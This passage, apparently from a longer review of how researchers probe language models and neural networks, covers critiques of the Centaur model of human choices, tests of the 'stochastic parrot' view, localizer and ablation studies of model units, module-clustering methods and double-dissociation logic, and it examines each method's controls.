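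Binz and colleagues also ran their own altered tests. Psych-101 includes the two-step task, a game in which players choose spaceships to search planets for treasure. Centaur predicted choices in a version with magic carpets better than the specialized model did (a loss of 0.51 against 0.61). The difference was larger for a game with three slot machines (0.42 against 0.98), after Centaur had trained on games with two or with more than three. Centaur also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although Psych-101 contained no logic experiments. These results make it very unlikely that Centaur had only memorized its training data.

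But in most of these tests, Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same button ten times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can learn this pattern without using any information about what the buttons do.

### Taking the task away

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depended on the task. They took the four tasks on which it had best fitted people's behavior and altered the transcripts in three ways. The first removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did. The second kept only the sequence of choices. The third replaced the instructions with an order to "always output the character J" and left the rest of the record unchanged.

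Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. Given only the sequence of choices, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, its fit got significantly worse in every altered version, which they take as a sign that it remains sensitive to context.

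The published experiment gave Centaur the instruction about J and measured how well it predicted human choices, which were often not correct answers. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* made the result sound simpler, reporting that the researchers had told Centaur "Please choose option A" and that it kept choosing the correct answers.

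Suppose a transcript begins with an order to always press J, and then records someone pressing I, J, I and I. You would conclude that the person was ignoring the order, and you might well guess that they would press I next. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and the past choices in the transcript were good evidence that this person wasn't following the order. Its failure to output J shows that it doesn't put instructions ahead of other evidence, but not that it can't understand them. A better test would give the order with no past choices and look at Centaur's first prediction, since almost any real participant would start by pressing J.

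The results are more damaging to the argument from Centaur's scores, because if Centaur can beat the specialized models without being told what the task is, beating them is not evidence that it has understood the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between a person's successive choices. When the researchers removed the past choices, Centaur did worse than the specialized models on some tasks.

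Both of these studies covered only a few tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. With two options, the loss from guessing is 0.69. If the model's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59, its advantage over guessing falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, and $R$ is 0.5.

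Removing the instructions left an average $R$ of 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding. This small loss is not surprising, because the record of a session usually makes the task fairly clear. But when Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced the details of what people saw and were told with placeholders, such as "a shape" for "a big white square", $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the past choices and minimal instructions, it was −0.26.

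On average, then, past choices alone don't explain how well these models predict people, though they may on particular tasks. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in an experiment where the trials were independent, but did change them in one where each question depended on the previous answer. A model that used the structure of the tasks would behave this way.

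A model that only lacked information could score 0 by guessing, so the negative scores mean that the altered transcripts misled the model. Some of the drop in score may have occurred because these transcripts were unlike anything in its training, as can happen with zero ablation. Training a new model on past choices alone would show how much those choices can predict.

### Prediction, simulation and explanation

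Another critique, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025), had Centaur make a whole series of choices itself, so that it could not rely on a record of a real person's choices. Binz and colleagues had also done this and reported human-like behaviour on three tasks, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur often failed. In a task where the rewards switch partway through, it sometimes did not adapt at all. It also failed to reproduce human behaviour in a gambling task from its training data, the same kind of task on which Binz and colleagues had reported a match. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it kept following old rules far more than people do.

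Critics also found that Centaur could recall far more digits and respond faster than any person could, according to Science (2025). Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition, and that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz agreed in The New York Times that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

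The two-step task illustrates the gap between behaviour and mechanism. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet but sometimes goes to the other. Suppose a player picks the red ship, it makes an unusual trip, and there is treasure. A player who repeats what worked will pick red again, while one who plans will pick the blue ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Some people mostly repeat, others mostly plan, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for such planning. Centaur might have learned one in training, but only examining its internal activity could settle that.

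Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results. Two later papers by members of the team are relevant to the dispute but don't address it directly. In one, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new experiments from a larger collection, Psych-201. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The effect is small, but it is further evidence that what Centaur learned carries over to new tasks.

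The other paper, Binz and Schulz's *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), makes it harder to treat good predictions as a sign of understanding. Its model, CORE, has roughly 100,000 times fewer weights than Centaur and learned only from transcripts of psychology experiments, yet it predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison probably favours CORE, which had trained on other people's sessions from the same studies, while Centaur's training data came from the smaller Psych-101. Still, CORE has none of the general knowledge of language and the world that Centaur got from Llama, so a model evidently doesn't need that knowledge to predict most of these choices well. CORE did worst at reproducing findings about language and social judgment, where such knowledge would help most.

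### Invented languages and the "stochastic parrot"

The Centaur dispute is about one model, but many people suspect that all language models work by superficial statistics. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which is now popular shorthand for a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this idea, that models rely only on patterns such as which words and symbols tend to occur together.

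The researchers described rules for invented languages in ordinary English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct outputs would be very unlikely in ordinary text. A model that only continued text in familiar ways should therefore fail. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, collecting 50 outputs per model for each rule.

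One set of prompts tested whether models just repeat whatever is in the prompt. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs after the first prompt, 0.2% after the second and 56.6% after the third, so listing the pairs had little effect unless the model was told to use them. OLMo and Qwen, with reasoning on, showed the same pattern.

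Other rules required models to add an irrelevant verb to each sentence, or to translate using both new vocabulary and new word order. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt, so copying could not help. Some models still produced exactly the correct answer. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight collections of training text for 19 telltale strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

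The exact matches are strong evidence against the strong parrot view, but some of the other measures are weaker. For example, Zimmerman and colleagues count a translation as a success if it is closer to the correct answer than random strings are, which a model could achieve by getting a few pieces right. They also say their results count against the parrot view even for models without instruction training, but Llama, the only such model they tested, gave the weakest results. After the third story prompt, it used the rare letter pairs no more reliably than after the second.

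A defender of the parrot view could reply that following a novel instruction is just a more abstract kind of pattern matching. Zimmerman and colleagues largely agree. They think almost anything a model does could be called pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough, and they see no sharp line between superficial patterns and meaning. They also don't claim that models understand as people do. They are wary of benchmarks because the superficially likely answer on an ordinary test is usually also the meaningful one.

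Both this study and the potemkin study tested GPT-4o. The model followed written rules for a language that nobody had ever used, but it failed to complete a simple rhyme that it had just explained. Neither result shows whether it understands other tasks, so each kind of understanding has to be tested over the range of cases for which someone claims it.

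## Which units respond to which tasks

One way to look for the part of a model responsible for an ability is to record every unit's activity during different kinds of tasks and find the units that respond more to one kind than to others. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain this way, and researchers have applied their method to language models with few changes.

### Localizers

A localizer uses two contrasting sets of stimuli to find the parts of a system that respond to one mental function. In the standard language localizer, a person lies in a brain scanner and reads ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words. Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the person's language network. Their position varies between people, so researchers locate them in each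 participant before testing how they respond to other things, such as arithmetic or music. Evidence also comes from people with brain damage confined to these areas, who can have severe trouble with language but still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, moved this method to language models in five steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, the same stimuli that neuroscientists use.
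2. Record the activity of every unit at the last token. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 has 131,072 units.
3. Score how reliably each unit responds more to sentences than to nonwords.
4. Rank the units and call the top 1% the model's language units.
5. Set the activity of those units to zero, test the model on language tasks, and compare the damage with that from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

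The score in step 3 is the t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average activity on sentences and on nonwords, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on nonwords. If its standard deviation is 1 in both conditions, $t$ is about 11, but if it is 5, $t$ drops to about 2.2 because the same difference is much less reliable.

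### The language network

Removing the language units severely impaired the models' language. Without them, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", where an intact model writes "jumps over the lazy dog". On BLiMP, a test in which the model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, the ten models averaged 82.7% when intact, 80.8% without the same number of random units, and 58.7% without their language units. Guessing would give 50%.

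The language units also behaved like the brain's language network on new material. They responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, and more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object to this evidence in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Some units in language models are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer, and even a slight disturbance to these outliers can break the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that the localizer may simply have found the outliers, and that setting them to zero would damage any ability.

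Large activity alone would not put a unit at the top of the ranking, because multiplying all its activity by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged. But a unit with unusually large activity might still respond reliably to the difference between words and nonwords, and random samples would include few such units. A fairer control would be units with equally large activity that don't prefer sentences.

Later work on grammar answers part of the objection. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to localize units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they split the sentences for a phenomenon in half, they found largely the same units with each half, with overlaps of 63% to 95%. With the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" assigned at random, the overlap was about 1%, so the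 localizer was not just finding the same outliers regardless of the labels. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Mean ablation also did more damage when applied to the localized units than to random ones.

So language models probably have units that respond to language and that they need to process it. But they may need these units for other tasks too. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, and therefore cannot do any task presented in words. A person who loses language can still do sums written in digits, but these experiments found no ability that the damaged models kept.

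### Localizers for reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One targets the multiple demand network, brain areas that become more active as a task gets more difficult. It contrasts 100 hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, with numbers between 1 and 20. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what people think. It contrasts ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. Both kinds of story describe something that misrepresents the world, but only in the false-belief stories is it a person's belief.

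AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialized reasoning units in three of ten models and of specialized social units in four. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test called MATH, where guessing would give 25%. They counted the first three models in the table as successes.

| Model | Intact | Without "reasoning" units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
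| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

Phi-3.5-Mini is the clearest success. Llama-2-13B could barely do the test to begin with, so it had little mathematical ability to lose. In Qwen2.5-3B, random units did just as much damage as the supposed reasoning units, so without the random control, the 9-point drop would have looked like good evidence for reasoning units.

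Zeroing Phi-3.5-Mini's social units lowered its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 51% to 18% and raised its accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 86% to 98%. Each question had two options, so a model that had only lost the ability to answer would score about 50%. The damaged model was probably naming the object's real location almost every time, whatever the character believed. Zeroing random units had nearly the same effect.

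In a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two localizers to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images as input. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times. They then tested the language models on three sets of false-belief questions and on MATH, and the vision-language models on two benchmarks that combine images with mathematical or other reasoning.

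If the localizers worked, zeroing the top units should have done the most damage. Instead:

- The top units did not do significantly more damage than the control units.
- On MATH, the bottom units did significantly more damage than either the top units or the random ones.
- On all three social benchmarks, the top units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than the top units from the social localizer.

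The last result counts most against calling the top social units a "social module". If the units for hard sums matter more to false-belief questions than the "social" units do, the name is wrong, or at least the localizer doesn't justify it.

### Active but not needed

A localizer finds units whose activity differs between two conditions, so it can miss units that a task depends on. Suppose a model can't add without a certain unit, but that unit is equally active for easy and hard sums. Its $t$ will be near 0, and the arithmetic localizer will miss it. A unit can also respond strongly to hard sums without being needed for them. Even among the grammatical units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found, zeroing those that responded most consistently to a phenomenon did not do significantly more damage.

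This may also explain why the bottom units mattered so much. Jamaa and colleagues chose the units with the lowest values of $t$, which are negative, and describe them as the least active units for the task. But a unit with a $t$ of −8 is reliably more active on easy sums than on hard ones, so it is active during arithmetic and may well be important for it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses a better control, choosing units whose scores are closest to zero.

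Jamaa and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. One is that the stimuli were too few and too narrow. This is very plausible for the social localizer, which had only ten stories of each kind. With so few, a unit whose average activity differs by one standard deviation between the two kinds would typically have a $t$ of about 2.2. But even if no unit responded to the contrast, about 1% would have a $t$ above 2.55 by chance, enough to fill the top 1%. Ten stories are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a human brain, but researchers already know roughly where to look there.

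The arithmetic localizer had 100 sums of each kind, so the more likely problem is its narrow range. Only the hard sums contain three-digit numbers, so a unit that merely responds to long numbers would rank highly. The localizer also covers only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes algebra, geometry and probability. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding other operations, logic puzzles and memory tasks, and keeping only the units that several different contrasts select.

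Their other explanation is that they looked at the wrong level of detail. They recorded only the residual stream after each layer. Zeroing one coordinate of that stream removes everything earlier layers wrote there, which may serve many purposes. They suggest looking at the activity inside each layer instead.

A more recent study supports the idea that the method was at fault. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose neurons inside the layers by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how active they were (a later section describes the method). They found largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. So the failed localizers are good evidence against calling the top-ranked units a module, but weak evidence that language models have no modules for these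 abilities.

Statistical significance doesn't help much here either. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports units selective for mathematics and for theory of mind in a model designed to have a brain-like layout. Selectivity, measured as $d'$ (the difference between two average responses in standard deviations), was 0.54 for mathematics and 0.15 for theory of mind. Both results were highly significant because each averaged over almost 600 units. But if responses follow a bell curve, a $d'$ of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen response to a false-belief question would exceed a randomly chosen response to a control question only about 54% of the time. Han and colleagues also note that the study did not test whether the model needs these units.

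### Dividing the units first and naming the groups afterwards

With a localizer, researchers choose an ability and look for its units. With other methods, they first sort all the units into groups and then investigate what each group does. They avoid assuming that a model's abilities divide up as human ones do, but their choices still affect which modules they find.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models was on a varied collection of texts. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and the texts together into $K$ modules, each with a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. It moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module most improves the product of two scores:

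$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

$A_{ij}$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on text $j$, so $\xi$ is high when neurons are active on the texts in their own module. $B$ is high when the modules are similar in size.

The second score, $B$, strongly favors modules of similar size. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules. If each module gets 50 neurons and 50 texts, $B$ is 2,500. If one gets 90 of each and the other gets 10 of each, $B$ is about 198. The uneven split would win only if its $\xi$ were more than 12 times as high. The algorithm would therefore tend to divide a model with one large general-purpose part and one small specialized part into two modules of similar size. Yu and colleagues added the score because without it the algorithm could produce one huge module and many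 tiny ones. That is sensible if the aim is a readable map, but it means that the even sizes are not evidence that the model itself is evenly divided.

The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one module, so it can't detect neurons shared between modules. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function.

Researchers also choose the number of modules. Yu and colleagues set $K$ to 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the algorithm returned that many modules each time. We can't tell from its scores which number is right. In the largest model, $\xi$ rose from 0.445 with 5 modules to 1.008 with 20, which favours more modules, but the product of the two scores fell by 86%, which favours fewer.

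Yu and colleagues named the modules last, inferring names such as "Algorithmic Programming" from a language model's summaries of texts that strongly activated each one. Algorithmic Programming was a single module when there were 10, but with 20 it split into more specialized ones, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". They take this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions inside the model. But sorting the same material into 20 groups instead of 10 will also produce narrower labels, whether or not the material falls into 20 natural kinds.

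A simple classifier given only the average activity of 20 modules could identify a text's category about 82% of the time in the largest model. With neurons grouped by k-means, a standard clustering method, accuracy was 79%, so quite different ways of dividing the neurons are almost equally informative. The result shows that different texts activate different neurons, but it gives little reason to think the boundaries between these particular modules are real.

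Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran into the same problem with independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging. It separates a recording into a chosen number of patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. The team chose ten patterns, which they called functional networks, and checked how often similar ones reappeared in new texts. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of the neurons in the two combined. There were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely, so ten patterns are too few. These counts would also fit larger models having no stable networks of this kind. Repeating the analysis with more patterns and longer texts would help tell these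 explanations apart.

### How to test a name

A name inferred from examples is a hypothesis, and other names may fit the same examples. Texts that activate an "Algorithmic Programming" module probably contain algorithms, but they also contain brackets, indentation and technical words. To find out which matters, a researcher could write new texts that separate them, such as an algorithm explained in plain English and a shopping list laid out like code. If the module responds to the shopping list and not to the explanation, its name should be something like "code formatting". Someone who knows only the name should also be able to predict which new texts will activate the module better than someone given a rival name.

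The new texts matter because choosing the best of many thousands of units makes them look more selective than they are. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several such claims across 17 models. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for particular concepts had a $d'$ of about 6 on the data used to choose them but only about 2 on new data. When Wu and colleagues searched for number neurons by ranking how closely each neuron's activity followed a straight line, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls as numbers get larger. When they used a ranking that allowed for curves, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range.

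Even if a module's name perfectly predicts when the module is active, it describes only what engages the module. Showing that programming selectively depends on the module would require ablating it, which Yu and colleagues did not do in their main experiments.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested whether their groups of model components were useful. They call a component of the model's architecture a "module" and a group of modules a "community". They pruned three models to estimate which modules mattered for which datasets, and linked each dataset to the cognitive skills it calls for. An algorithm then grouped modules that served similar skills into communities. The communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but when the researchers grouped the skills in the same way, the groups did not match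 standard categories such as memory or social cognition.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on datasets matched to each community. If a community specialized in certain skills, training only its components should work better than training a random set of the same size. Training the community changed the weights more than training a random set did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the components worked best. This is evidence against using the communities to guide fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about where the skills were before fine-tuning, because randomly chosen components may have learned the skills during it. Damaging a community without retraining would test this more directly.

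## What breaks when a part is damaged

Damaging a part can show whether a task depends on it, but researchers need a second task to tell whether the damage is selective. Neuropsychologists have long compared tasks this way in patients with brain damage. They look for a double dissociation, which the table illustrates with invented accuracies for a network that can do sums and judge grammar.

| | Sums | Grammar |
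|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Part A damaged | 50% | 88% |
| Part B damaged | 87% | 55% |

Without the last row, this would be only a single dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs sums and spares grammar. That is weak evidence that part A is for sums, because sums may be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run. Running and walking use the same knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, both of the network's tasks might use the same 100 units, with sums needing any 90 of them and grammar any 60. Removing 20 units would then ruin the sums and leave the grammar intact, even though no unit is specific to either task.

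The last row rules this out. If sums simply needed more of a shared resource, no damage could ruin grammar and spare sums.

Scores that cross don't always show that two tasks rely on separate parts, though. Suppose a system scores 80% on sums and 65% on grammar after light damage, but 20% and 40% after heavy damage. Both scores fall as the damage grows, so one shared resource could explain them if the two tasks depend on it in different ways. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes this pattern, which can look like a double dissociation, as a resource artefact. In the table, sums scores are higher after damage to part B than after damage to part A, while grammar scores show the reverse, so the two rows can't just be different amounts of the same damage.

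### Double dissociations without modules

Even a genuine double dissociation may not come from two modules. The best-known example is a network that the psychologist David Plaut described in 1995. It reads words by way of their meaning. Units for letters activate hidden units, which activate units for features of meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then adjusts the pattern of features until it settles.

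When Plaut cut connections between the letters and the hidden units, the network lost mainly abstract words, such as "rent". When he cut connections to the clean-up units, it lost mainly concrete words, such as "tent". Patients show a similar contrast. Bullinaria cites one who could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

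Both kinds of word use both sets of connections, so the network has no separate module for abstract or concrete words, although the usual reasoning would infer one for each. *Commentary on Thomas* explains the result by the number of features of meaning Plaut gave each kind of word. Concrete words had more, so they made better use of the loop and depended less on the route from the letters.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, and the two kinds of word need those jobs to different degrees, so it is not surprising that damage to them has opposite effects. This seems right, but it also shows that the usual reasoning goes wrong when it infers what a part does from the words it affects. The double dissociation correctly revealed two different parts without showing what they do, so naming them after those words would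 have misdescribed them.

Other networks produce opposite deficits from damage to a single part. Malharin and colleagues built a simpler version of Plaut's network, with no hidden units, in which letters connect directly to features of meaning and the features connect to one another. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones. But at every level of damage, some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words, so damage to the same set of connections produced both halves of a double dissociation.

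*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes such results to the tails of a bell curve. Random damage has slightly different effects each time, and anyone who picks the most extreme case on each side will find two opposite deficits. A clinician with two striking patients can't easily rule this out, but an experimenter can repeat the damage to a network hundreds of times and report the average.

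Small networks are especially prone to this problem, because a single unit can carry much of an output and act almost like a module. Bullinaria found that many apparent double dissociations disappeared in networks with far more units than the task required. But one, between common irregular items and rare regular ones (English verbs include both kinds), survived in a large network without modules. Removing units affected these items differently from removing connections.

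The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure in general, and that each case should be judged individually, together with other evidence. Such evidence is relatively easy to get for artificial networks.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already fully understand. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console and removed the transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

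Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some other transistors stopped only one game. By the logic of damage studies, there might be a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, which together would form a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game may fail because it happens to use that operation. They would not expect the results to carry over to other games. If they had tested 300 games, the "Donkey Kong transistor" would probably have stopped many of them.

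Jonas and Kording's processor example is a good argument against naming a part after the only task in a small set that fails without it, but not against damage studies in general. They think their experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of running whole games. They also accept that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. What a damage study can show therefore depends on which tasks the experimenter compares and what they count as a part.

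### Separate functions without separate neurons

The obvious parts of a neural network are its units, but a task may depend on a combination of units instead. Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations by multiplying the network's activity by a matrix. If $h$ is the list of all the units' activities at one moment, then

$$z = Qh$$

is a new list of the same length, in which each number can be a mixture of units. They divided $z$ into a block for task A, a block for task B, and a residual block for everything else. To damage task A, they set its block to zero, used $Q^{-1}$ to turn the result back into ordinary activity, and let the network carry on. They did this at every time step.

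The matrix can have more or less freedom. Saha and colleagues defined three levels, each of which includes the one before:

- *Permutation.* $Q$ only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- *Rotation.* $Q$ can mix units but has to preserve all lengths and angles.
- *Bounded linear map.* $Q$ can also stretch and skew the activity, as long as the process is reversible and the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest stays below a limit.

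A network of two units shows why the extra freedom can help. Suppose that task A depends on the activity of unit 1 and task B depends on the sum of both units. If the activities are 3 and 2, task A needs the 3 and task B needs the total of 5. Zeroing unit 1 leaves 0 and 2, which harms both tasks. A rotation can't separate them cleanly either, because the two relevant directions are 45 degrees apart and would have to be at right angles to fall into separate blocks. But a linear map can:

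$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we set the 3 to zero and apply $Q^{-1}$, the units' activities become 0 and 5. This removes the number task A uses, but the activities still sum to 5, so task B is unaffected.

To find a suitable $Q$, Saha and colleagues trained it together with simple readouts, so that each block alone contained enough information to produce the right answers for its task. They then damaged each block and calculated a double dissociation index:

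$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(C_A, C_B),\ 0\big).$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after damage to its own block, and $C_A$ is the drop after damage to the other block. $\Delta_B$ and $C_B$ are the corresponding drops for task B. In the invented table, the intended drops are 40 and 35 points and the unintended ones are 3 and 2, so the index is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. An index of 0 means that the larger unintended drop was at least as large as the smaller intended one, so the damage may still have had an effect.

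In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process input over time, on 11 tasks. Each network had 256 units. They chose two tasks that should have nothing in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other, report which of two stimuli was stronger. They compared networks of softplus units, whose activity is never negative, with networks of tanh units, whose activity lies between −1 and 1.

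| Blocks made from | Index in softplus networks | Index in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Combinations found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the first row, the researchers assigned whole units to a task according to how much more their activity varied during that task than during the other. A computer search for a better assignment raised the index in tanh networks only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had looked for specialized units in such networks, found few, and concluded that the networks were not modular. The new results contradict that conclusion, at least for these two tasks, because an experimenter can separate two functions in a network even when it lacks separate neurons for them.

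### What the controls rule out

We would expect some of the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 in any network. Every permutation is also allowed at the rotation level, and every rotation is also a linear map, so the best possible index can only stay the same or go up as the matrix gets more freedom. The small drop in the softplus networks, from 0.73 to 0.70, shows that training doesn't always find the best map. With enough freedom, a search might be able to separate any two tasks.

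Saha and colleagues tested the damage on 500 trials per task that they had not used to train the map, which rules out a map that works only on its training trials. But these trials came from the same network and the same two tasks, so they can't show whether the search would also separate tasks that share mechanisms.

During training, the researchers regularly checked how selective the damage was and kept the version of the map that did best. The index of 0.47 was also the highest among all the block sizes and limits on stretching they tried. For both reasons, the true separation is probably somewhat weaker than 0.47 suggests.

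The best control gave other pairs of tasks the same advantages. One pair was comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, and another was comparing them with and without a cue about which stimuli to ignore. The tasks in each pair share most of their work, and the highest index for either pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. So the search doesn't automatically separate whatever two tasks it is given.

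Further controls come from 10 tanh networks that received noisy information about motion and colour at the same time, with a signal that determined which one they had to report. The index was close to zero with whole units or rotations. The table shows average accuracy after damage to blocks found with a linear map; guessing would give 50%.

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
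| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of about 0.28. The index could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because accuracy started only 37 points above chance. Comparing the index between tasks with different chance levels is therefore risky.

For each network, Saha and colleagues compared the trained map with 100 random maps that had exactly the same amounts of stretching. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. This is a weak comparison, since a small random block may contain little that either task needs. In a harder test, the researchers trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, and these had an average index of only 0.01.

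The controls make it very likely that the separation exists in the networks and is not only a product of the search. But removing everything outside the two blocks (the residual row) harmed motion and colour about equally, so the two functions also depend on something they share. The experiment covered only three of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 tasks, so it does not show that the network has 11 modules.

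### Retrieval is not damage

Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning separate in language models. They tested retrieval and removed nothing from the models, although they call the result a dissociation "under subspace ablation" in the abstract.

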